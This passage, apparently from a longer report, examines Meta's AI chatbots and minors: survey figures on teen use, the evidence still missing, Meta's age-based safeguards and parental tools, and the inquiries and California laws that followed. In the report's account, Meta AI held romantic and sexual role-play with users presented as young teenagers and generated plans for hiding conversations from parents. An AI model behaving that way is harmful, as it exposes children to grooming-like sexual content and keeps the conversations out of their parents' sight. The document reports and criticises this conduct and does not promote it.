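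None of these figures is specific to Meta. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) comes closer, with a survey of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. About six in ten used Instagram, 31 percent used Facebook and 24 percent used WhatsApp, so most had an app that offers Meta AI. According to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, 20 percent had used Meta AI, which amounts to several million American teenagers, compared with 59 percent for ChatGPT. The Meta AI figure may leave out some who talked only to AI characters, since a teenager chatting with "Big sis Billie" on Instagram might not think of that as using Meta AI.

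Few children seem to use Meta's chatbots as their main AI. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and asked which AI they used most often. About 2 percent named one from a social media company, a category that combined Meta's AI with Grok and Snapchat's AI.

If teenagers flirt with Meta AI as often as they flirt with chatbots in general, then 1.6 percent of US teenagers have flirted with it (Pew's 20 percent multiplied by the 8 percent who reported romantic or flirtatious use). But they may flirt with Meta AI much less, because many people open it only to look something up, or more, because Meta let it play romantic partners when its biggest competitors did not.

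Surveys also cover bad experiences, but only in general terms. Of the 758 companion users in Robb and Mann's sample, 34 percent had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, most of them only once or twice. In the March 2026 survey, 17 percent of children who used chatbots had seen something they felt "wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age". Either answer could refer to sex, violence, insults or bad advice. The true shares could be higher, because a 13-year-old who feels flattered by a romantic reply may not see anything wrong with it.

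The results vary considerably with the age group and the wording, as the table shows. The table includes two further surveys. One, by the US mental health charity JED, covered students in schools enrolled in its programmes, who may not be typical of all students. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on the other, an international survey by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. The figures on casual conversation and emotional support are from Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), which draws on Pew's autumn survey.

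| Survey | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, April–May 2025 | 1,060 US teenagers aged 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Same survey | Same sample | Romantic or flirtatious use | 8% |
| Pew Research Center, September–October 2025 | US teenagers aged 13–17 | Casual conversation with a chatbot | 16% |
| Same survey | Same sample | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
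| Same survey | Same sample | Ever used Meta AI | 20% |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | US high school students | Had a romantic AI relationship or knows someone who has | About 20% |
| JED, October 2025–April 2026 | More than 5,500 US students | Talking to AI for companionship | More than 10% |
| Gallup, published November 2026 | More than 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Used AI as a companion | 33% |

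### The records that could give a number

No public source shows how many minors had sexual conversations with Meta's chatbots. The best evidence would be the conversations matched to the ages registered on the accounts, and Meta has both.

Meta could estimate how many teenagers were exposed without reading every chat. It could take conversations from accounts registered to minors between January and April 2025, use software to pick out those that look sexual, and have people check a random sample of the rest to see how many the software missed. The company has experience with this kind of work, since its researchers have already measured false refusals on real user traffic. Its existing filter logs would probably give too low a number because of the exemption for romantic role-play.

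A count by registered age would miss teenagers who signed up as adults, as well as younger children who lied about their age to get an account. There may be many such children. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of Americans aged 9 to 12 have used one, although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. Meta could find some of these children by searching chats for users' stated ages.

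Meta has not said whether it still has the conversations from early 2025. It used teenagers' data at the time, and in 2023 it had told Senator Markey that it was imperative to "build models on data from teens, as well as adults". In September 2025, Markey repeated his question about research on young users. He had concluded from Meta's earlier silence that it was either hiding such research or not doing any.

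New Mexico's attorney general may have seen some usage records. The state won access to Meta's chatbot records, but Axios reported at the time that it was not yet clear which ones the company would have to produce. The messages that later became public are about Meta's decisions and do not include a count of conversations.

Meta sorts its users by age and place. An expert witness in the New Mexico case used Meta's internal data to report that Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024. In its August 2026 decision, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court gave no such figure for chatbots. It found that harmful engagement on Meta's platforms "extends to users interacting with Meta's chatbots in a sexualized way". For this finding, the court relied on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can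 misuse the chatbots. That testimony is evidence of a danger, but not of how often it occurs.

Parents cannot supply the missing information because Meta lets them see the topics of their children's chats but not the conversations, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026). Researchers could ask teenagers to donate their chat histories, but those with the most embarrassing chats would be the least likely to volunteer.

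### What studies of young users have measured

Lauren Girouard-Hallam, a University of Michigan researcher who studies how children relate socially to technology, told the Journal in April 2025 that it was too early to say much about how chatbots might help or harm child development, but that giving young people unlimited access was risky at best. "If there is a place for companionship chatbots ...", she said. The Journal expected rigorous studies of young users and existing AI characters to take at least another year, and Girouard-Hallam doubted that any very large company would pause to apply their findings.

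More than a year and a half later, researchers have surveyed tens of thousands of young people. But no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured what romantic or sexual role-play with a chatbot does to minors. The studies are about emotional support, companionship or AI use in general, and most questioned each person only once.

The largest study covered 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 at four school boards in Ontario, Canada, between May 2025 and March 2026. According to the University of Ottawa's website, about one in five had used chatbots for emotional support or personal advice. These students were significantly more likely to have serious emotional problems, to feel isolated and to doubt that they mattered to others.

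JED's researchers found a similar pattern in the United States. Students who turned to AI in emotional distress reported poorer mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 54 percent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used it less than once a month or never. These figures include AI use for homework and games, so they measure companionship even less directly. Gallup's survey also found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend.

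These are correlations, and the researchers at JED, Common Sense Media and Gallup warned against reading their results as proof of cause. For example, a girl whose classmates bully her might start talking to a chatbot every night. The bullying could explain both her loneliness and her chats, even if the chatbot has no effect on her or helps a little. The chatbot could also make things worse by taking up evenings when she might have made a friend. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by surveying her once.

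There is good evidence that troubled teenagers seek out chatbots. Surgo Health, a research company, surveyed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 and classed 9 percent of the AI users among them as "emotionally entangled superusers". MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports that many in this group had experienced bullying, violence at home or parents who put them down. If so, they would probably have had worse mental health than their peers even if they had never used a chatbot.

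Following the same people over time gives better evidence. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a study in the journal *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who increased their use of social chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, based on their answers to a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt. The evidence for harm therefore depends on the measure, and teenagers could react quite differently from adults.

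Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest the link may run both ways in young people too. Children with worse mental health seek out AI, and using it may then add to their problems. Maheux and her colleagues were about to publish a study of middle school students in one state.

The most direct experiment would assign some children to sexual role-play and compare them with others, but no ethics board would allow it. Researchers could instead study what happens when a company withdraws a chatbot. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025, researchers could have questioned its teenage users before and after the change and compared them with teenagers who used other services.

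Robb and Mann cite the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become emotionally attached to an AI companion. His death is a strong reason for caution, but it did not involve Meta's chatbots, and one case cannot show how common such harm is.

### Arguments from grooming and one-sided attachment

Much of the case against romantic chatbots for minors therefore relies on comparing them with harms that psychologists understand better. In grooming, an adult wins a child's trust, encourages secrecy and gradually makes sexual contact seem normal. Meta AI did some of this in the Journal's tests when it moved from romantic scenes to sexual ones and generated plans for avoiding a teenager's parents.

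The comparison has limits, because a chatbot cannot meet a child or blackmail one for its own gratification. But a 13-year-old who has spent weeks in a secret romance with an adult character may be less alarmed when a real adult suggests the same thing. This is plausible, and many parents would consider it reason enough to ban such role-play, but researchers do not appear to have tested it. Estimates of online abuse do not settle the question either. An expert in the New Mexico case estimated that 70,784 children in the state experienced technology-facilitated sexual abuse in 2023, but Meta did not release Meta AI and its first AI characters until September of that year.

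Comparisons with parasocial relationships are less clear. Having an invisible friend or a crush on a pop star does not harm most children, but a pop star does not answer them as a chatbot does. Girouard-Hallam pointed to somewhat closer evidence from studies of children's bonds with cartoon characters and smart speakers. She said these bonds can become unhealthy, especially when it comes to love. But the smart speakers in those studies were far less persuasive partners than a chatbot that can play a boyfriend for hours.

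Researchers at Arizona State University argue that adolescents learn how to handle relationships through emotionally charged moments with friends, family and romantic partners, and that AI companions could replace some of that practice. Their concern applies even to a chatbot that never mentions sex. They base the argument on what psychologists know about development, and the survey data they cite show only that many teenagers use AI.

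### Reported benefits

Most teenagers who use AI companions do not seem to be replacing their friends with them. Among the companion users in Robb and Mann's survey, 80 percent spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and only 6 percent spent more time with the AI. Thirty-nine percent had practised social skills with a companion, such as starting a conversation or expressing emotions, and then used them in real life. These figures are self-reported, and the survey did not test whether the teenagers' skills had improved.

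Chatbots, though imperfect, may also reach young people who would otherwise get no help. A study by RAND, a US research organisation, found that nearly one in five young people used chatbots for mental health advice. Powers Health's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 92 percent of these users found the advice at least somewhat helpful, although the researchers warned that this might reflect flattery more than good advice. The Washington Times (2026) reports from the same paper that four in ten teenagers with a recent major depressive episode received no mental health services.

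However, 63 percent of the young people who sought such advice had told nobody. Privacy helps a teenager who is too ashamed to talk to a parent, but it makes adults unlikely to notice when a conversation goes wrong. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, only a third of the children who had seen something inappropriate from a chatbot told a trusted adult.

There is a reasonable case for letting a 17-year-old write a mild love story with a chatbot, since teenagers have always explored romance in fiction and a chatbot will not pass their messages around school. Those reasons are a poor defence of a chatbot that leads a 13-year-old into a sexual scene. The benefits that teenagers report, mainly advice and practice in talking to people, do not require the chatbot to play a lover.

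## What Meta changed for teenagers

According to Meta, its chatbots no longer play romantic partners for teenagers. In the spring of 2025, the company stopped Meta AI from going beyond kissing in role-play with users registered as teenagers. Four months later, it said it would train its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers at all. Nearly every change since then works only if Meta knows or suspects that the user is a teenager, and outsiders have tested few of these changes.

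### April 2025: a separate Meta AI and a blocked page

Meta gives teenagers a separate version of Meta AI based on the age registered on their account. This change has the best evidence of any Meta made, because both the Journal's last tests and Common Sense Media's assessment found an improvement on teen accounts. It did little for users who only stated their age in conversation.

The limit on the celebrity voices seems to have covered adults too. The Wall Street Journal wrote that Meta had "sharply curbed" explicit audio conversations in the licensed voices, and it did not mention the user's age. If so, the limit would also protect a 14-year-old whose account lists her as an adult. Nobody appears to have published a new test of the voices.

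On 29 April, three days after the Journal's article, 404 Media reporters tried to open AI Studio from several Instagram accounts with registered ages under 18. *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* reports that they got an error message, while accounts registered to adults could still open it. The tests show that this limit, based on registered age, worked that day, but not when it began. They covered only the page where people create and find characters, and the Journal had noted that users could also reach characters through Meta's messaging features.

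Only weeks earlier, on 10 March, Meta's head of generative AI safety, Ella Irwin, had said at the SXSW festival that AI safety guardrails had gone through an "overcorrection" and that "we do want to move more in the direction of enabling freedom of expression". Meta had received some of the Journal's transcripts about a month before she spoke.

### August 2025: retraining and fewer characters

Meta announced its next changes on 29 August 2025, two weeks after Reuters revealed the rulebook. It would train its systems not to flirt with minors or discuss suicide or self-harm with them, and would temporarily limit which characters minors could use (Singh, 2025, *Meta to add new AI safeguards after Reuters report*). MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training* adds that the chatbots would also stop discussing disordered eating with teenagers and direct them to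 expert help. The changes were to reach all teen accounts in English-speaking countries within a few weeks.

Meta's announcement was about teen accounts, which suggests that the changes applied to users who had registered as teenagers. The training probably also covered users who told the chatbot they were minors, because the guidelines that Business Insider obtained in September banned romantic role-play with any minor.

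There is little evidence on whether the retraining worked. Common Sense Media's assessment appeared the day before the announcement, so it mostly describes the earlier system. Meta has not published results of its own.

Meta limited teenagers to a select group of characters that promoted education and creativity. According to MediaPost, the characters they lost included two sexualised ones made by users, "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl".

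### October 2025: film ratings and planned controls

On 14 October 2025 Meta said that teen accounts on Instagram would by default show only what might appear in a PG-13 film, and that the same standard would apply to AI chats. PG-13 is the American rating for films that may be unsuitable for children under 13. Teenagers could not change the setting without a parent's permission (Ortutay, 2025, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*). The standard applies to accounts that Meta treats as belonging to teenagers and took effect first in English in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

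A film rating is easy for parents to understand but poorly suited to role-play. Many PG-13 films contain a love story and a kiss, which a 13-year-old only watches. In a role-play she is one of the characters, so a chatbot playing an adult could court her without writing a line that would look out of place in such a film. Meta's later *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) is clearer, stating that under the default teen setting Meta AI is "trained not to engage in sexual or romantic conversations with teens".

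Meta now calls the setting "13+". In April 2026, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, which runs the American rating system, Meta edited its announcement to explain that the association does not rate or endorse anything on Instagram. The standard had not reached Japan a year after its launch, according to CoRRiENTE's *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site.

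On 17 October, Mosseri and Wang described three controls that Meta planned to give parents from early 2026. Parents would be able to turn off their teenager's one-on-one chats with AI characters, block individual characters, and see the topics their teenager discussed with the characters and with Meta AI. They would still be unable to turn off Meta AI itself, even though the Journal's most serious finding was about that assistant. In 2024, Zuckerberg had reportedly opposed letting parents turn it off.

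### January 2026: the pause on characters

Meta removed teenagers' access to the characters before it had delivered the controls over them. It announced on 23 January 2026 that teenagers everywhere would lose access in the coming weeks, until a new version was ready. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that this covered anyone who had given Meta a teenager's birth date, and anyone who claimed to be an adult but whom Meta's software suspected of being a teenager. The pause does not depend on what a user says in a conversation. Teenagers could still use Meta AI.

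Meta said it made the change because it was building better characters and wanted the parental controls to apply to those. It was also about to go on trial in New Mexico and Los Angeles over harm to children, which may have affected the timing.

The pause covered every character, including Meta's own. The Journal reported that in late 2024 Zuckerberg had approved barring registered teenagers from user-made characters. That decision did not cover the characters Meta had made, so teenagers could still talk to "Big sis Billie" and "Older bro Zach" in the summer of 2025. This mostly explains why there were still characters to pause after the earlier decision.

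That still does not explain why "Step Mom" was on the list of newly forbidden characters in August 2025. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* likewise says Meta was about to keep minors away from chatbots that users had designed for sexual role-play. Meta must have carried out the 2024 decision slowly or incompletely. One likely gap is the messaging features, since blocking the AI Studio page would not necessarily have stopped teenagers from opening a character through those features. Meta has not explained the discrepancy.

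| Step | Characters closed to teenagers | Characters still open to them |
|---|---|---|
| Decision of late 2024 | Those made by users | Meta's own |
| Block found in April 2025 | Those on the AI Studio page | Meta's own, and possibly users' characters reached through messages |
| Limits of August 2025 | All but a select group | Those for education and creativity |
| Position in October 2025 | All but a limited group | Those for education, sports and hobbies |
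| Pause of January 2026 | All | None |

Meta did not say who made the characters in the limited group of 2025. They could have been Meta's own, user-made characters it had approved, or both.

Meta said it was pausing teenagers' access to characters "completely", in a statement quoted by Engadget. Nobody appears to have published a test of the pause. But an account limit is much easier to get right than a model's replies, and any teenager with a correctly registered account could show if the limit failed.

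Meta does not appear to have restored teenagers' access to AI characters by December 2026. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reports that the company planned to bring them back in a special version for teenagers, limited to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. But Meta has announced no such launch, and its later tools for parents concern its assistant, Meta AI. In August 2026 it stopped users from creating or editing characters, and by October *Explaining AI Studio* (Rijo, 2026) was referring to Meta's use of the name AI Studio in the past tense.

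*Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes Waddle World, a new app in which children raise a virtual pet, much like a Tamagotchi. The app is separate from the characters on Instagram and Facebook, so it does not seem to mark their return.

### How Meta estimates age

Meta starts with the birth date a user gives. It then uses what it calls age prediction technology to look for accounts that list an adult age but may belong to teenagers, and treats those users as teenagers. Mosseri and Wang do not describe the method or say how often it is wrong. Software of this kind generally looks for clues in a person's activity, such as birthday greetings that mention an age or friends who are mostly 14. It estimates the probability that the user is a teenager, and the company decides how high that must be before it acts.

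Any such threshold will miss some teenagers and wrongly flag some adults. Suppose that 1 million accounts list an adult age and 20,000 of them belong to teenagers. If the software finds 80 percent of the teenagers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the adults, it will catch 16,000 teenagers, miss 4,000 and treat 19,600 adults as teenagers. Meta could lower the threshold to miss fewer teenagers, but would then restrict more adults. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse.

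Restricting an adult by mistake does limited harm. The adult loses access to the AI characters, gets tamer replies from Meta AI, and may have to provide an identity document or a photo of their face if Meta asks for proof of age.

Failing to identify a teenager is more serious, because nearly all the other protections depend on Meta classifying the user as one. A 14-year-old whom Meta takes for an adult gets the adult version of Meta AI and can open the characters, and her parents can't use the tools meant for teen accounts. Her only remaining protection is how the model responds when she mentions her age. Meta has not said whether it would also reclassify her account if she told the chatbot "I'm 14", though doing so would be sensible.

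The system can also mistake a young child for a teenager. A ten-year-old who signs up as 13 gets the protections for teenagers, although Meta's rules bar her from having an account.

Checking identity documents would catch more false birth dates but reduce everyone's privacy. Meta has resisted court-ordered age verification. Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026) reports that Meta said it would have to withdraw its services from New Mexico if a judge there ordered age verification. Meta's settlement with 51 attorneys general, which it announced in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), also includes age assurance.

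### 2026: topics and alerts for parents

Parents got the first of the promised tools in April 2026. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) explains that parents who supervise a teen account can see the topics their teenager has asked Meta AI about over the past seven days. The topics are broad, such as school, entertainment, writing, or health and wellbeing, and each includes narrower categories like fitness or mental health. A topic appears even if Meta AI refused to answer. The tool was first available in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Brazil.

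Parents can see up to ten topics at a time but no messages from either side, and the teenager can see the same list, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. This protects teenagers' privacy, but the tool would probably not have revealed the conversations the Journal found. Romance is not among Meta's example topics, so a parent might see only that her son had used Meta AI for "writing" or "entertainment" and find no reason to worry.

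The alerts announced on 16 July 2026 are more specific, but they are about suicide and self-harm. Meta built a separate AI system to find conversations in which a teenager may be at risk, including those with only a subtle reference to self-harm. A person reviews each flagged chat before Meta alerts the parent. Meta says it will send the alert even if the teenager's meaning is ambiguous, and accepts that this will worry some parents for no reason. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) describes the same choice for earlier alerts about Instagram searches, but warns that too many unnecessary alerts would make them less useful.

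The July alerts started in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. In Australia they cover only 16- and 17-year-olds, as Capital Brief notes, presumably because Australian law keeps younger children off the major social networks. Meta also said it was building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI, whether with a teenager or an adult, suggests an imminent risk of suicide.

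More than 75 clinicians who specialise in teenagers' mental health reviewed Meta AI's replies to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm. Meta did not say how many replies they found acceptable, or how many real crises the alerts miss. It has not described a comparable review of how Meta AI handles romantic or sexual approaches from teenagers.

In July, Meta also extended a stricter setting called Limited Content to Meta AI. Parents have to turn it on, and Meta AI then declines a wider range of prompts. The setting could help families worried about role-play, but Meta has not listed the extra subjects it covers.

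On 5 October 2026 Meta began offering the topic list and the Limited Content setting to parents worldwide in the separate Meta AI app. Until then, as Hutchinson notes, the topic list had covered only the AI features inside Meta's other apps, so a teenager could keep a conversation off the list by using the Meta AI app. CoRRiENTE names Meta AI, Facebook, Messenger and Instagram as the apps covered, but not WhatsApp, where teenagers can also use Meta AI.

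Meta added Facebook searches to its self-harm alerts at the end of the month, according to *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (Bell, 2026). Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) describes the alerts as covering Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI.

All these tools depend on the age Meta has for the account and on a parent having set up supervision. Meta says the number of American teenagers under supervision more than doubled in a year, but it doesn't give the number. If the share rose from 2 percent to 5, for example, most families would still have none of these tools.

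### The argument over parental controls

The children's advocacy group Fairplay argues that a list of topics shown to parents makes parents, rather than the platform, responsible for safety, according to Android Central's *Meta gives parents a way to see what their teens are asking*. In October 2025, after Meta announced the film standard, Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, told the Associated Press that such announcements were about "forestalling legislation that Meta doesn't want to see" and reassuring worried parents.

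Critics also had reason to doubt that the features would work. Fox Business' *Meta to allow teens' parents to disable private chats with AI* cites a September 2025 report that had found several of Instagram's safety features did not function effectively.

Meta responds that the controls add to protections that apply automatically. Mosseri and Wang acknowledge that parents "already have a lot on their plates" and present the tools as a simple way to help them. A parent also knows things that Meta does not, such as whether a 15-year-old who asks about self-harm is writing an essay or has just lost a friend. Families also reasonably differ about what a teenager of 13 or 17 should be allowed to do.

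Larry Magid, who heads ConnectSafely, supports the alerts. He believes teenagers have a right to privacy but parents need to know if their child may be in danger, and he thinks Meta has struck the right balance. He is not a fully independent judge, because his organisation wrote Meta's parent guide. But his argument is a good one, since few people would want a company to keep quiet after noticing that a child was thinking about suicide.

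The case for parental controls is much weaker for sexual role-play. No sensible family wants a chatbot to seduce its 13-year-old, so the decision doesn't need to be left to each family's values. Parents are also badly placed to stop such conversations, because they are private and embarrassing, and the topic list doesn't show what was said. Meta's protections depend on teenagers' ages, and it needs parents' help to get those right. Its website for families advises parents on how to talk to teenagers about providing their real age.

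In September 2025, Senator Markey asked Meta to bar minors from its chatbots entirely. A ban would be easy to enforce on registered teenagers and would require nothing from their parents, but it would also take away an assistant that many of them use for schoolwork, and teenagers with false birth dates would still get in. Four months later, Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters but let them keep using Meta AI. Of Meta's changes since the Journal's article, the pause probably best protects registered teenagers from romantic characters, and it works even if their parents never use the supervision tools.

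## Inquiries and new laws on chatbots and minors

On 27 May 2025, a month after the Journal's article, the attorney general's offices of 28 states wrote to Meta's chief legal officer, Jennifer Newstead. These offices enforce state consumer-protection laws and can sue companies that break them. In the letter, sent on the South Carolina Attorney General's letterhead, they alleged that Meta AI exposed children to sexually explicit content and let adults practise grooming "on an AI victim", and that Meta had failed to warn parents.

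The offices relied almost entirely on the Journal. Of the letter's 26 footnotes, 22 cite Horwitz's article and two cite another story in the same newspaper, so the letter isn't separate evidence. It does add one detail about the conversation with the "Submissive Schoolgirl" character, in which the tester posed as a middle-school principal.

The states put six questions to Meta and asked for answers by 10 June. Later documents and statements go some way towards answering them.

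| Question | What later became public |
|---|---|
| Did Meta remove guardrails to allow sexual or romantic role-play? | Messages from 2024 mention work on romance chatbots, but only the Journal's unnamed sources describe the decision to relax the limits |
| Was such role-play still available? | Yes, for adults. Meta's rules still allowed romantic role-play with them in August 2025 |
| Was it available to users under 18? | Meta's rules allowed romantic conversations with children until August 2025 |
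| Was role-play with characters under 18 available? | Adults could still have such romances in April 2025 |
| Did Meta intend to stop it for users under 18? | Meta announced on 29 August 2025 that it would train its chatbots not to flirt with minors |
| Did Meta intend to stop it for characters under 18? | Guidelines from September 2025 banned it when a user asked the chatbot to play a minor |

The question about users under 18 was probably the most awkward, because a full answer in June would have revealed, two months before Reuters did, what the rulebook permitted. But a letter like this has no legal force, so a company can decline to answer. Attorneys general who want more can formally demand documents or sue.

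### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Senators complained to Zuckerberg in April 2025 and wrote again after Reuters revealed the rulebook in August. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri also opened an inquiry by the Judiciary subcommittee he chairs. An inquiry gives a senator more leverage than a letter because Senate committees can issue subpoenas.

Markey gave Meta until 29 September to answer his questions. He asked for a copy of the rulebook and for new examples of acceptable replies to minors who bring up unsuitable subjects. He also asked whether Meta's chatbots would stop or flag a conversation if a user claimed to be under 13, which the rulebook's sample reply to an eight-year-old did not do.

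In late August, 44 attorneys general from both parties warned Meta and other AI companies in a letter that they would hold the companies accountable if they knowingly harmed children. The letter drew on Meta's rulebook and on reports about other companies' chatbots. By then the officials could cite Meta's own written permission, which was much harder for the company to dismiss than a newspaper's tests.

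The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can legally require companies to give it information. On 11 September 2025 it ordered Meta, Instagram, Alphabet, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and Character.AI's owner to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, approve characters, enforce age limits and make money from engagement. The answers could include figures that Meta has never published, such as how often its chatbots broke the company's rules with minors.

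These orders are part of a study and are not accusations of lawbreaking. The FTC can publish what it learns or use it to open a case, but its studies are slow. It ordered social media companies to hand over information in December 2020 and published its report nearly four years later.

### Who is responsible for what a chatbot writes

American law usually protects a website from lawsuits over what its users post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a man sends a sexual message to a 13-year-old on Instagram, her family can sue him but generally can't sue Meta for publishing the message.

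When Meta AI sends the message, Meta's own system wrote the words, not another person. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling content is different from producing it. She was commenting on the rulebook as a whole, and was puzzled that Meta would let its chatbots generate material such as a passage on race and intelligence, but the distinction applies equally to romantic conversations with children.

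Meta could reply that users provide part of the content through their prompts. Section 230 protects a company only if someone else provided the information, and under the statute anyone who helped create or develop information is a provider of it. In a 2008 case about a flat-sharing website, a federal appeals court asked whether the company had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Meta would have a weak case under that standard, because in the Journal's tests Meta AI wrote the sexual scene after a supposed 14-year-old said that she was ready.

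Section 230 protection is less clear-cut for characters made by users, because their creators write the instructions. A court might protect Meta from a claim about a creator's description of a character but not from a claim about what the character then said. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 hearing that Section 230 would not cover material generated by AI, but his remark is not binding.

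A company without this protection can still argue that the First Amendment covers its chatbot's replies as speech. Character.AI made this argument when Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue and wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits over minors' use of chatbots in early 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. Garcia's was among them, so her case ended without a final decision on whether the output was speech.

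Even if chatbot replies are speech, states have some power to protect minors from sexual material. The Supreme Court ruled in 1968 that a state may stop shops from selling minors sexual magazines that adults can buy. In June 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check their visitors' ages. These decisions would help a state defend a ban on explicit role-play with minors. They would help much less with a ban on romance or flattery, since neither is sexual in itself, and in 2011 the court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors.

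Consumer-protection law avoids some of these difficulties because a state can base its case on what a company told customers or how it designed the product. For example, a state could argue that Meta misled parents by describing its AI tools as "available to everyone" without mentioning romantic role-play. New Mexico used consumer-protection law in its successful lawsuit against Meta. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states used it against OpenAI in October 2026. They accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults.

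### California's law of 2025

Lawsuits under general laws are slow and uncertain, so legislators also wrote rules specifically for chatbots. On 13 October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). It applies to chatbots that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The law can cover general assistants. An official analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), gives ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, and Meta AI is a similar product.

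When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell her that she is talking to an AI. In long conversations, it must remind her every three hours and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing "visual material of sexually explicit conduct" or directly stating that she should engage in such conduct. People injured by a violation of the law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

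Most of what the Journal found would have been legal under this rule. The chatbots described sexual scenes in text or speech, and the rule on sexual material covers only visual material. Narrating a sexual scene is also different from telling a girl to have sex. A lawyer might argue that asking a 14-year-old whether she is ready for sex amounts to telling her to have it, but a court could easily disagree. A chatbot that courted a minor and stopped at a kiss would clearly have complied.

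The law now requires companies to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which contradicts one point in Meta's old advice to parents.

Newsom vetoed a stronger bill on the same day. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have kept companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of sexually explicit interactions with them. Meta AI as it was in January 2025 would have failed that standard. Newsom feared that the bill could amount to a complete ban on chatbots for minors. His concern was reasonable, because almost any language model can produce sexual text if its safeguards fail.

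Senator Stephen Padilla, who wrote the 2025 law, then tried to fix its wording with SB 300. The bill would have replaced "visual" with "facilitating the exchange of", extending the law to written role-play. It would also have required companies to prevent such material entirely, regardless of the measures they had taken. The state Senate passed it 38 to 0.

Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that a single bad reply could make a company liable regardless of its safeguards or good faith. The committee's analyst answered that if the bill did create that much liability, it "raises significant questions about the safety of these products for minors". The groups were right that no company can guarantee a model's replies. The analyst's answer is also reasonable, because a company can choose not to offer its chatbot to 13-year-olds if it cannot prevent sexual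 replies to them.

The American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch praised the bill for covering companies that should know a user is a minor, but according to the official analysis, the duty begins only once a company actually knows. The difference would matter to a teenager whose account has a false birth date. The Assembly left it unresolved when it moved the bill to the inactive file on 30 August 2026, as CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026) records.

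### California's law of 2026

A day later the state Senate gave final approval to a broader bill by Padilla, SB 1119. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 with 12 other bills on children's online safety. SB 1119 is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported the bill.

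The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), addresses behavior much closer to what the Journal found. Companies that let children under 18 use companion chatbots must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from engaging in obscene matter with a child, "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child", claiming to be human, or encouraging the child to hide the conversations.

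The rule on romance will probably have more effect than the rule on obscenity. California's definition of obscene matter is narrow, and lawyers could argue for years about whether a particular sexual scene fits it. A declaration of love is easier to recognise and usually comes before any sexual content. The romance rule would have applied when Meta AI role-played beach walks and kisses with 13-year-olds, and when it professed love to a 12-year-old in Kristen Bell's voice.

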